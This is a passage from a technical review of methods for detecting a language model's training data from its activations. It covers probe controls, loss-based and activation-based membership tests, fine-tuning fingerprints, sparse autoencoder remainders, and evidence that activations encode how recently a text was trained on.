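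Shuffling should preserve the groups in the data, so if a dataset has five sentences about each person, all five should receive the same shuffled label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) kept whole sequences together when shuffling labels, and the control probes' accuracy on a two-way task stayed between 0.498 and 0.502. Shuffling labels only among examples that share a property can test whether a probe detects more than that property. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predicted which of a model's intermediate states would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States at earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and the real probes' AUROC exceeded that of these controls by 0.26 to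 0.28 on average. With biographies, shuffling only among people whose names have the same number of tokens would show whether a probe detects more than name length.

Shuffling all the labels can't show whether a probe reads training exposure or differences between the texts, because it breaks the labels' link to the texts' dates as well as their link to training. A probe that sorts Wikipedia pages only by year would pass this control.

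In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a different use of random labels for studying probes of grammatical properties such as parts of speech. In their *control task*, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it throughout, so if "bank" has label 7 in the fitting data, it also has label 7 in the test data. A probe can learn this only by memorising each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on parts of speech.

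A control task for membership would give each person a random label and put sentences about the same person in both the fitting and the test data. A high score would show that the probe can memorise people's labels from the activations. If the data is split by person instead, the probe cannot learn the labels of people it was not fitted on, so the control task mainly checks that the split works.

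Researchers disagree about how to interpret a high control score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that seemed, from other evidence, to learn little by itself. The method still scored 74.5% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real task. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help a probe learn random labels. That assumption is also doubtful when the labels are assigned to people, because an activation that identifies Ilse Tandy makes her random label easy to learn, even for a very simple probe.

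### Loss, length and the size of activations

A model's *loss* on a text measures how poorly it predicts the text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ tokens. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on members, often by more than on comparable non-members. Activations in late layers determine the model's predictions, so a membership probe may detect little more than that the model is predicting well or is confident about the next word. Such a signal does come from training. However, it would not show that the model represents membership separately from how well it can predict the text.

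To test whether a probe detects more than loss and confidence, a researcher can fit a small classifier to the fine-tuned model's loss and its confidence in the next token, then add the probe's score as another input. If the score doesn't improve predictions for new people, the probe has found nothing beyond loss and confidence. The classifier should also include the starting checkpoint's loss, since some texts are easy for any model to predict. Braun's text-only baseline also includes loss, but from an unrelated model that has not trained on the texts. This controls for how predictable each text is without removing the effect of training on the studied model's loss.

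Loss can be a misleading sign of exposure. Nik Khah tested it on the same six novels, with non-members that were mostly one-word edits. The AUROC fell from 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies in the training data to 0.59 for those with 10 to 99 and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. If the test measured memory, the AUROC should rise with the number of copies. For the famous lines, the AUROC was 0.83, and replacing the edited non-members with ordinary modern sentences raised it to 0.94. Both figures are imprecise because there were only twelve lines.

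Nik Khah then compared the losses of OLMo-2 and Pythia models on the same sentences. The two families trained on different collections, so a sentence from *Moby Dick* might occur a hundred times in one and ten times in the other. Subtracting one model's loss from the other's cancels most of what makes the sentence easy or hard to predict. Across 747 sentences, each compared only with others from the same novel, a model tended to have a lower loss on sentences it had trained on more. The rank correlation was −0.084 for the 7-billion-parameter pair (p = 0.016) and −0.065 for the larger pair (p = 0.067), less than 1% of the variance in each case. Comparing whole novels gave a correlation of −0.94 for the smaller pair, but with only six novels this may mean that one family has lower loss on certain authors regardless of exposure. The study, by a single researcher, covers loss after pre-training,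 and repeated passes over a small fine-tuning set may leave a much stronger trace.

Differences in text length are easier to deal with. Braun's protocol sorts the texts into ten bands by length and makes sure each band has the same number of texts from each set. A classifier given only the length is another simple check.

Activation size, or *norm*, needs a separate control. Suppose members' activations are on average 10% longer than non-members' but point the same way. If the non-members' mean is $\mu$, the members' mean is $1.1\mu$ and the difference of means is $0.1\mu$. The "membership direction" would then be the direction of the average activation, and it would give a high score to any text that produces large activations. Dividing each activation by its norm before fitting the probe removes this difference. If the AUROC then falls to 0.5, the probe was relying only on size. Training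 could still have caused the size difference, but that would hardly support the idea of a special direction for membership.

### When activations come from two different models

The controls so far assume that members and non-members pass through the same fine-tuned model. Comparing two fine-tuned models introduces a further difference. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter.

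A probe separated the activations of the two versions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 for four models and 0.9997 for the fifth. In the controls, probes on the models before fine-tuning reached only 0.72 to 0.84, probes with shuffled labels stayed between 0.495 and 0.500, and a classifier given only answer length was near chance.

Zolfaghari then trained two more adapters for each model on random subsets of data unrelated to whether answers were correct. A probe distinguished these two adapters with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Fine-tuning on any data therefore seems to change the activations in a recognisable way, and the probe for correct and incorrect answers could have been using that change. Testing the starting checkpoint could not have revealed this, because it has no adapter.

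The direction that separated the unrelated adapters was almost at right angles to the one that separated correct from incorrect answers, with an average absolute cosine below 0.05. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would also have a cosine near zero, so this is weak evidence that the two signals are distinct. Removing the fingerprint direction increased the probe's log-loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes, by 4% to 23%. Zolfaghari concludes that the signals are largely but not entirely separable.

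Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such a fingerprint can also reveal what the training data were about. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 unrelated web texts and computed the average change in activation, $\delta$, at each of the first five tokens. Adding a multiple of $\delta$ to a fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote made it produce text resembling its training data. For example, one model wrote a cake recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent with access to this information identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that lacked it but could put 50 prompts to the models.

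This shift appears even on texts that have nothing to do with the training data, so it is not a sign of membership. In an ordinary probe on one model, it does little harm. If it adds the same $\delta$ to every activation, the difference of means is unchanged:

$$(\mu_1 + \delta) - (\mu_0 + \delta) = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

A researcher might instead estimate a membership direction from the average change in members' activations between the starting checkpoint and the fine-tuned model. That average includes the shared change $\delta$, so the direction would give almost any text a higher score after fine-tuning than before. Subtracting the average change among non-members removes $\delta$.

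Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace after broad fine-tuning for chat. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents usually failed to identify the subject. Sometimes the mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well. A thousand biographies in the same format are a narrow dataset, so fine-tuning on them should produce a strong shift.

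Two models can still be useful if the design cancels the fingerprint. The researcher fine-tunes one copy of the starting checkpoint on half of the people and another copy on the other half, so each person is a member for one copy and a non-member for the other. For each person, the researcher subtracts the second copy's activation from the first's, then compares these differences between the two halves. The subtraction removes most of what is specific to each text, and the comparison removes any fingerprint that is the same for every text.

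### Braun's protocol and the uncertainty of a baseline

Researchers who want to know whether a published model trained on a benchmark usually have neither a random split of the texts nor a checkpoint from just before the exposure. Braun's protocol is meant to work without the checkpoint, but it still requires exchangeable sets. A random split before training is the ideal way to get them. A held-out part of the same collection, or new questions written to match the old ones, can serve as a less exact substitute. The protocol gives no verdict when a text-only classifier can tell the sets apart.

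Under the *prefix rule*, researchers read activations before the answer appears, for example by cutting a biography sentence short at "was born in". A probe with access to the answer could merely measure the inflated benchmark score that the researcher was trying to explain. It could also falsely indicate contamination if the questions in one set are slightly easier.

Braun fits a probe at every layer and looks at how accuracy changes with depth. The embedding layer, which comes before the first transformer layer, only records which tokens are in the text. A probe can therefore already detect differences in vocabulary there, while a trace of training should emerge later. The test multiplies each layer's accuracy by a weight and sums the results, using weights that add up to zero. If three layers have accuracies of 0.60, 0.63 and 0.66 and weights of −1, 0 and 1, the sum is 0.06. Subtracting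 the same text baseline from all three accuracies would leave the sum unchanged, so it doesn't depend on the number of features in that baseline.

However, differences between texts can also become easier to read at deeper layers. Braun estimates this effect from a placebo comparison between two groups of non-members, chosen to differ on the surface about as much as members and non-members do. Neither group contains members, so any change with depth must come from the texts. The final statistic is

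$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\big(A_\ell - A^{\text{placebo}}_\ell\big),$$

where $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $w_\ell$ is the weight. If the placebo accuracies in the example are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65, their sum is 0.05 and $T$ is only 0.01. Braun compares $T$ with its values under shuffled labels, refitting the probe each time. The protocol also requires four further checks: random labels, random directions, comparisons between random halves of the non-members, and matching for length.

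In simulations without any trace of training, a sound test should find a false signal about 5% of the time. Each part of the design replaced a simpler one that had failed in these simulations.

| Simpler design | Highest rate of false signals | Rate with Braun's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the accuracy of a text baseline | 98.8% | 2.5% |
| Assume text differences are equally readable at every layer | 71.7% | 5.0% |
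| Resample the items without refitting the probe | 8.7% | 2.0–2.5% |
| Estimate the placebo from half as many items | 21.7% | 6.7% |

The replacements were imperfect, and in some simulations the recentred test still found false signals 8.3% of the time. On real models, Braun confirmed that text differences are easier to read at some layers than at others. For WikiMIA, placebo accuracy varied across layers by 12.6 points in one Pythia model and by 29.1 points in another. A text-only classifier had an accuracy of about 0.86 on that dataset, so the protocol gave no verdict. None of the four comparisons between the Pile's training and held-out data showed a signal.

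The most informative test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated by adding a random part of PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical reasoning, to its training data. Because the split was random, the included and excluded questions were exchangeable, and the text-only classifier was close to chance. Braun tested questions that appeared 7 times and questions that appeared 50 times, using either the whole record or only the question. Only one of the four results looked significant (p = 0.0075), and it came from the whole record at 7 copies. A trace of exposure should be stronger at 50 copies, but neither result there was significant.

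The explanation was that Braun had treated the placebo's value as known, although it depended on how the non-members were randomly divided. Repeating the division eight times showed that the placebo varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the statistic did under shuffled labels. When Braun included this variation, the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and the protocol's result was again inconclusive.

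Braun's single-author preprint found no contamination signal in any comparison where the sets were exchangeable. This does not rule out that models have a direction for familiarity. The test could have missed a weak signal, especially after Braun widened its margin of error, and a linear probe would miss a non-linear signal. Results about pre-training also don't show what happens when a model is trained repeatedly on a small fine-tuning set.

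For fine-tuned models, researchers can replace the placebo with probes on the same texts and the same layers of the starting checkpoint. This baseline is also an estimate, so the final p-value should account for its uncertainty.

### What each control removes

| Control | Rival explanation it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The members and non-members were different kinds of text | Unequal processing after the lottery; what kind of training trace the probe detects |
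| Non-members from the same domain | The probe recognises the topic | Differences in date, author or style |
| Blind text baseline | Simple features of the text explain the score | Features that the baseline lacks but the model represents |
| Probe refitted on the starting checkpoint | The model could already tell the texts apart before training | Text differences that fine-tuning made easier to read |
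| Shuffled labels with refitting | The score comes from overfitting or a leak in the procedure | Any real difference between the texts |
| Control task | The probe has memorised individual words or names | Whether a high control score is due to the probe or to the activations |
| Loss and confidence | The probe only detects how well the model predicts | Recall that these measures do not capture |
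| Text length and activation norm | The texts, or the activations, are simply longer in one set | Differences in content or direction |
| Activations read before the answer | The probe detects the model's reaction to the answer | Confidence about an answer the model is about to give |
| Two adapters trained on unrelated data | Any two fine-tuned models would look different | How far the fingerprint overlaps with the signal of interest |
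| Repeated estimates of the baseline | The result depends on one lucky baseline | Bias that all the estimates share |

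## How well can membership of a text be read from activations?

Researchers have reported AUROCs from about 0.55 to more than 0.99 for classifiers that use a model's activations to distinguish its training texts from other texts. Many of the highest scores come from tests where the texts themselves differ between members and non-members. One group obtained scores of about 0.98 after a random split, but did not report testing its classifier on the starting checkpoint.

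### Texts from different dates

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, studied models whose pre-training data is unknown. To get labelled members, they fine-tuned a proxy model on texts they had chosen. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations of one of the proxy's layers and applied it to the model they wanted to investigate. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report an AUROC for this method of 0.698 on WikiMIA, 0.673 on computer science papers from arXiv and 0.574 on mathematics papers. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues also object that the proxy may not work like the original model, and that some of its fine-tuning texts may already have been in the pre-training data.

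Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues instead fitted small neural networks directly to labelled activations from Pythia and GPT-Neo models, all trained on the Pile. These classifiers reached 0.99 on WikiMIA, but they could learn WikiMIA's difference in dates, so the score may not mean that the method is better at detecting membership. The probe fitted on a proxy had learned from a different comparison, so the dates could help it only if they affected activations in much the same way as fine-tuning did.

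The blind baselines of Das and colleagues indicate how much the dates could contribute:

| Dataset | Blind baseline (AUROC) | Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.987 | 0.99 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.964 | 0.98 |
| Wikipedia, split by date | 0.799 | 0.93 |
| arXiv, split by date | 0.756 | 0.86 |
| arXiv, adjacent months | 0.684 | 0.93 |

On WikiMIA and the Gutenberg books, the blind baselines leave almost no room for improvement. The other gaps look more promising, but the most promising one, for arXiv papers from adjacent months, may not reflect membership at all. If these are the papers from February and March 2023 that Das and colleagues examined, both groups are newer than the Pile, which dates from 2020, so no Pythia or GPT-Neo model could have trained on either. The AUROC of 0.93, which is 0.25 above the blind baseline, would then measure how well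 a classifier can date a paper from its activations.

This is also why a later result by Dai and colleagues is hard to interpret. They fitted a linear probe to each layer of Qwen2-7B, using a newer and harder version of WikiMIA. The AUROC peaked at 0.78 around layer 20, well above a blind baseline that used word frequencies and surface statistics. But as the arXiv papers suggest, a probe can beat such a baseline by a wide margin without detecting membership. The labels are also uncertain, because Qwen2's training data is not public and an early date shows only that a page could have been in it. If some pages labelled as members were not in the training data, the mislabelling would weaken a real membership signal but would not reduce the difference in dates between the two groups.

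### Held-out texts from the same collection

Taking non-members from a held-out part of the training collection avoids most of this problem. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) did this with MIMIR, a benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the training and held-out parts of the Pile. It also used WikiMIA and a similar set of book passages.

The memTrace method uses summary statistics about how a model processes a text, rather than a single direction in its activations. These include how far the activation at each token moves from one layer to the next, how uncertain the prediction would be at each layer, and how widely each attention head spreads its attention. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicts membership from these statistics. The models were all pre-trained, without further fine-tuning. The average AUROC was 0.85. On MIMIR's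 Wikipedia, PubMed Central and Hacker News texts, the other tests in the comparison, most of which use only a model's outputs, scored between 0.47 and 0.54.

These scores are surprising, because Braun's protocol found no signal in four comparisons between the Pile's training and held-out data. Makhija and colleagues' own results also contain an unintended check. The Pythia models trained on the Pile, but Meta trained LLaMA-7B on a different collection. Whether a Wikipedia page fell into the training part or the held-out part of the Pile says little about whether LLaMA trained on it. memTrace should therefore score close to 0.5 on LLaMA, but it does about as well as on a Pythia model of similar size:

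| MIMIR texts | Pythia-6.9B (AUROC) | LLaMA-7B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PubMed Central | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hacker News | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GitHub | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The classifier therefore seems to detect something other than exposure, possibly a difference between the texts. MIMIR leaves out held-out texts that share too many 13-word runs with the training data. Makhija and colleagues' main experiments used a lenient limit of 80%. With a limit of 20%, the AUROC on GitHub code rose from 0.67 to 0.81 for the smallest Pythia model. They conclude that overlap makes members harder to distinguish, but the rise could come from the same mismatch that Duan and colleagues created by selecting non-members for low overlap.

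Padding could also explain the result. Makhija and colleagues ran texts through the models in batches of 32, padding the shorter ones. If members and non-members were in separate batches, the amount of padding could have revealed which texts were members, regardless of what the model had trained on.

memTrace was also tested on texts in which another model had replaced about 15% of the words. For Wikipedia and Pythia-1B, it flagged 14.6% of the altered members, and 91% of the texts it flagged were altered members. If the test had equal numbers of members and non-members, memTrace flagged only about 1.4% of the altered non-members. Small edits therefore weaken whatever memTrace detects but don't remove it entirely. Memory of the wording would produce this pattern, but a difference in style or formatting between members and non-members might too.

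Dai and colleagues got much lower scores when they studied post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. They took members from two parts of the published post-training data for Tulu3, an open model, and used held-out examples as non-members. One part was the multilingual instructions of Aya, and the other was the chatbot conversations of WildChat. The best linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.553 on Aya and 0.605 on WildChat, both at the second-to-last layer.

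If the scores are normally distributed, these AUROCs mean that members scored higher than non-members by an average of 0.19 standard deviations on Aya and 0.38 on WildChat. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would correctly classify about 54% of the Aya texts and 57% of the WildChat texts. These figures may be slightly too high because each AUROC is the best of many layers. Dai and colleagues compared the probes with a blind baseline and with shuffled labels, but a probe on the model that Tulu3's developers started from would have been a better check.

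Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues found a similarly weak signal in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that accepts text and images. The AUROC was 0.57 on Magpie, the one text-only dataset they took from the model's training data. They paired each text with a black image because the model requires an image. Low scores are not surprising, since a single example may have little effect on the weights in large training mixes like these.

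### A random split before fine-tuning

For *Was My Data Used for Training?* (NDSS security conference, February 2026), Tan, Luan and colleagues collected 6,000 Wikipedia pages, 6,000 news articles and 6,000 arXiv papers, all published after the models' original training data ended. They fine-tuned seven models on a random part of each dataset for three or four passes and used the remaining texts as non-members.

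Their method, called NART, cuts each text into pieces of 128 tokens, puts each piece in a prompt and reads the activations at the prompt's last token in every layer. For GPT2-xl, it reads 6,400 numbers per layer, four times the width of the residual stream, so these are probably the neurons inside each MLP. A neural network converts the activations into a point in a new space, and learns from triplets of texts. Each triplet contains an anchor $a$, a text $p$ from the same group, and a text $n$ from the other group. The network minimises

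$$\max\big(D(a,p) - D(a,n) + 1,\; 0\big),$$

where $D$ is the distance between two points. For example, if $p$ is 0.4 from the anchor and $n$ is 0.9 from it, the loss is 0.5. It falls to zero once $n$ is at least 1 further away than $p$. To classify a new piece, NART finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label. The pieces of a text then vote.

Tan and colleagues took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each dataset and trained the classifier on three-quarters of them. The AUROC ranged from 0.967 to 0.999. Three blind baselines scored near chance, between 0.489 and 0.526, as expected when texts are randomly assigned as members or non-members. NART also recognised paraphrases of the texts, with AUROCs from 0.953 to 0.997 on the four models tested. Tan and colleagues conclude that NART relies more on meaning than on wording.

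A linear classifier did fairly well on the same activations. With 200 labelled arXiv papers, logistic regression on all the layers reached 0.946 to 0.962. Tan and colleagues also tried a single-layer linear probe like the one Liu, Zhu and colleagues used, and it scored 0.721 to 0.839 across the three datasets.

Some of these results are hard to believe. If they are sound, a fine-tuned model's activations show almost perfectly which texts it was trained on. Yet a simple test based on the model's loss had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.53 on four of these models. Assuming normal scores, an AUROC of 0.53 means that members and non-members differ by about 0.1 standard deviations, while 0.99 means they differ by 3.3. For these results to be right, fine-tuning would have to change the activations of members enormously while hardly improving the model's predictions of them.

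The scores by layer are also strange. NART reached an AUROC of 0.993 on Wikipedia and 0.989 on arXiv using only the first layer of LLaMA3-8B, where the model has done very little processing. On news, the AUROC was 0.507 at layer 1, 0.987 at layer 7, 0.569 at layer 18 and 0.991 at layer 25. Tan and colleagues attribute the variation to unstable low-level features in the early and middle layers, but this does not explain the near-perfect scores at layer 1.

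NART also did well on models that Tan and colleagues had not fine-tuned. It separated the Pile's training and test data with an AUROC of 0.923 on Pythia-12B, where other methods have found little or nothing. All these results could be explained by the researchers accidentally processing members and non-members differently. They could test for this by training NART on the starting checkpoint's activations.

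NART transferred better to some new kinds of text than to others. After training on news and arXiv papers, it scored between 0.972 and 0.989 on Wikipedia, but after training on Wikipedia and arXiv, it scored only 0.712 to 0.889 on news. Part of what it learns therefore seems specific to the type of text it was trained on.

Dai and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems also had a random split, but it was too small to confirm or contradict these results.

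### Evidence outside the features of a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that researchers train to describe activations in terms of components they can interpret. It has a dictionary of directions, called *features*, often tens of thousands of them, and uses only a few to describe any one activation. A common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d,$$

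where $h$ is the activation and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in $z$ gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ gives its direction. During training, the autoencoder tries to make the *reconstruction* $\hat h$ close to $h$ while a penalty keeps most of $z$ at zero.

The reconstruction is never exact, so each activation has a remainder, $e = h - \hat h$. A membership score divides in the same way:

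$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \hat h + w \cdot e.$$

A small remainder can still reveal a lot about membership. Suppose the reconstruction's part of the score averages 0.3 higher for members than for non-members, with a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group. Its AUROC is then 0.57. If the remainder's part averages only 0.2 higher but has a standard deviation of 0.4, its AUROC is 0.64.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, listed for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports this kind of pattern, using separate membership detectors trained on the reconstruction and the remainder. In controlled experiments with Pythia models, detection was weaker from the reconstruction than from the full activation, and detectors recovered much of the lost signal from the remainder. Detection was also better from the remainder than from the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model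 and autoencoder, across six architecture families. Activation norm, text length and word counts did not explain the pattern, and neither did a test with shuffled labels. Better detection from the remainder does not alone show that membership is easy to detect, since both AUROCs could still be close to 0.6.

One plausible reason is that researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on large amounts of general text, so the autoencoders tend to learn features for common patterns. A change that fine-tuning makes for a few thousand texts may be too rare to get its own feature.

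This is a problem for audits that examine only the features. Suppose a hospital wants to hide which patients' letters it used to train its model. An auditor finds the features that respond more strongly to those letters, sets them to zero, and confirms that a detector can no longer identify the letters from the other features. But if the edit leaves the remainder $e$ in the activation, someone with a detector trained on $e$ may still recognise a patient's letters.

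Deleting the remainder, the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, would damage the model. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) studied the nonlinear part of this remainder, which no linear function of the activation can predict. Replacing activations with their reconstructions increases the model's loss, and the nonlinear part accounts for a proportional share of the increase. Training another autoencoder on the remainder may not help much either. The paper found that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features and that autoencoders trained on it perform worse.

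### Do activations add anything to output probabilities?

Output probabilities are easier to obtain than activations, and after fine-tuning they can reveal membership very well. The strongest tests also use the starting checkpoint. In EZ-MIA, Ilić and colleagues calculate how fine-tuning changed the log-probability of each token:

$$\delta_t = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{start}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

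The score uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong, and divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. If the changes at three such positions in Ilse Tandy's biography are +1.2, +0.4 and −0.2, the score is 1.6/0.2, or 8. If the changes for someone not picked in the lottery are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.1, the score is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

Wrong guesses are informative because training pushes up a token's score most when the model gives that token a low probability, and only members get this direct push. The push on the score before the softmax is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.05 therefore gets a push 9.5 times as large as one with a probability of 0.9.

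Ilić and colleagues tested EZ-MIA on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each of three collections. When they fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2, EZ-MIA reached AUROCs from 0.950 to 0.993, compared with 0.725 to 0.742 for the loss alone. On a set of news articles, using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning reduced EZ-MIA's AUROC from 0.993 to 0.553 for GPT-2 and from 0.999 to 0.840 for Llama-2-7B. Comparing a probe on a fully fine-tuned model with an output test on a LoRA model would therefore be misleading.

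Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, replaced the formula with a trained classifier called LT-MIA. For each token, it receives 154 numbers that describe the outputs of the fine-tuned model and the starting checkpoint. They trained it on 30 combinations of transformer and text collection. Its average AUROC was 0.908 on seven new transformers, compared with 0.887 for EZ-MIA and 0.622 for the loss alone, and 0.936 to 0.972 on three models with other architectures. They argue that memorisation leaves its signature in the output distribution and not in the computation. The transfer shows that different models have a similar signature in their outputs. But LT-MIA received no activations, so these results don't show whether activations contain further evidence.

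In principle, activations contain at least as much information as outputs. If $h_t$ is the final activation at position $t$, after the model's usual rescaling, and $u_v$ is the readout's vector for token $v$, the log-probability of the next token in the text is

$$\log p(x_{t+1}) = u_{x_{t+1}} \cdot h_t - \log \sum_v \exp(u_v \cdot h_t).$$

Anyone who has the text, the readout and all the final activations can compute the loss. A linear probe can't compute it, because it multiplies every activation by the same vector $w$, while the loss uses a different $u$ for each next token. So a probe may miss evidence of membership that is present in the loss. It may also find evidence in earlier layers that never reaches the output.

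Direct comparisons between activation probes and output tests have given conflicting results. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, NART scored at least 0.967, while the best of five output tests scored 0.752. But none of the five used the starting checkpoint, which greatly improves output tests and can usually be downloaded for a fine-tuned open model. On Dai and colleagues' mathematics problems, the loss did better than the probes, with an AUROC of 0.61, but the probes were at a disadvantage because, unlike the loss, they had to be fitted on a small dataset. A fair comparison would give both methods the starting checkpoint and enough labelled texts, then measure whether adding the probe's score to EZ-MIA's improves detection.

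Even a probe that improved detection would be difficult for many people to use, because it needs labelled examples of the texts that the model under investigation was trained on. A patient who suspects that a hospital trained a model on her letters is unlikely to know whose other letters it used. Tan and colleagues report, however, that 50 labelled texts were enough for NART. LT-MIA needs no labels from the model under investigation, only its output probabilities and those of the starting checkpoint.

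## Does the signal record that something was seen, how recently, or how often?

When fine-tuning ends, the model has trained on members, usually recently and several times. A probe that separates Ilse Tandy from somebody the lottery left out could be responding to any of these three facts. This matters if training continues. If a hospital trains its model on last year's letters and then on this year's, a probe that mainly detects recent training would find this year's patients and might miss last year's.

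Most of the evidence on this question comes from *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov et al., ICLR 2026). In its main experiments, the model trained on data about every person, and only the timing differed.

### Six stages of fine-tuning

The training data contain answers to four questions about each famous person, such as when they were born ("1st century BC") or what they did ("actor"), for a total of 64,000 question-and-answer pairs. Because random aliases replace the names, the starting checkpoint can't connect the answers with anything it learned about, for example, Cleopatra. The aliases are meaningless strings such as "sjdhf" in the synthetic version of the data and phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" in the natural version, where the wording of the sentences also varies far more.

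Krasheninnikov and colleagues divided the 16,000 people into six groups of about 2,600 and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on one group after another, with five passes over each. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, constant. By the end, the model had trained on all six groups equally often, but it had made 25 passes over the other groups since it last trained on the first.

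For each pair of groups, they then fitted a probe to activations from an unseen question. These are the accuracies on new people, at the last token in layer 13 of 16:

| | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Stage 2 | | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Stage 3 | | | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Stage 4 | | | | 0.62 | 0.78 |
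| Stage 5 | | | | | 0.62 |

Stages are easier to distinguish when they are further apart, and also when they are more recent. Among pairs two stages apart, accuracy rises from 0.59 for stages 1 and 3 to 0.78 for stages 4 and 6. If the activations contained evenly spaced dates, pairs the same distance apart should be about equally easy to distinguish.

The pattern looks more like a fading trace. Suppose each stage leaves a trace of strength 1, and every later stage multiplies it by 0.6 (an illustrative number). After stage 6, the six traces have strengths of 0.08, 0.13, 0.22, 0.36, 0.6 and 1, from oldest to newest. The gap between stages 5 and 6 is 0.4, compared with only 0.05 between stages 1 and 2.

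### An axis through the stage averages

Fifteen probes for fifteen pairs of stages might use fifteen unrelated directions. To see whether one direction contains the whole order, Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the activations of each stage's people, which gives six points, $c_1$ to $c_6$. They took the difference between the first and the last, and averaged it over two training runs and four test questions:

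$$a = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\big(c_1^{(j)} - c_6^{(j)}\big).$$

The stage averages lined up along this axis in the order of training in all four plotted runs, even though the axis depends only on the first and last stages. If the axis reflected something peculiar to those two stages, the four middle stages would fall along it in an arbitrary order, which would match the order of training by chance one time in 24. Each run had its own aliases and test question, and two of the runs were not used to construct the axis.

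Other pairs of stages gave nearly the same results. Even $c_5 - c_6$, which uses only the two latest stages, put the four earlier ones in the right order. The exceptions were $c_1 - c_2$ and $c_2 - c_3$, which misplaced a few neighbouring stages in several runs. This is unsurprising because the differences between old stages are small, so the estimates of them are noisy.

The averages lie on a line only in this projection. In the full activation space they follow a slight curve, and the best-fitting line accounts for 72% of the variance among them. The best-fitting plane through the averages accounts for only about 1% of the variance among individual activations, so training order has a small effect compared with everything else that distinguishes one alias from another.

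The lines from the four runs were also roughly parallel. At the last token of the question, the cosine between probes from two runs was 0.53, even though the runs used different aliases and questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues infer that the direction probably existed in the starting checkpoint, because they would expect fine-tuning to create a different one each time. I would treat that inference with caution. Both runs started from the same weights and trained on the same kind of data with the same settings, so fine-tuning could have created similar directions twice.

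They also consider why pre-training would produce such a direction. If documents on the same topic tended to appear close together, a model could predict better by favouring what it had learned recently. They find this explanation less plausible because it requires the pre-training data to be in a non-random order.

### What moves a group along the axis

To interpret the axis, Krasheninnikov and colleagues first tracked where the six groups fell on it after each stage of training. The group the model had just trained on was at one end, the groups it had not yet trained on were at the other, and groups from earlier stages were in between. This fits a scale that runs from no exposure to recent exposure.

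From stage 4 onwards, however, the oldest group was indistinguishable on this axis from groups the model had not trained on. The untrained groups were still always separate along a second axis, which runs from groups not yet trained on to the stage 1 group. Being in the training data therefore seems to leave a trace separate from recency, at least in the averages. A membership probe fitted only to recent members might miss that trace and fail on older ones.

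The second axis also put all six stages in order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that earlier findings of a direction for known and unknown entities might reflect this richer signal about timing, or that both might reflect some form of confidence. But they built some recency into the axis, which weakens the argument. They averaged the stage 1 group's position over the checkpoints after stages 1 to 5, and that group was the most recent at the first of those checkpoints. Using only the checkpoint after stage 5, when that group was old, would be a cleaner test.

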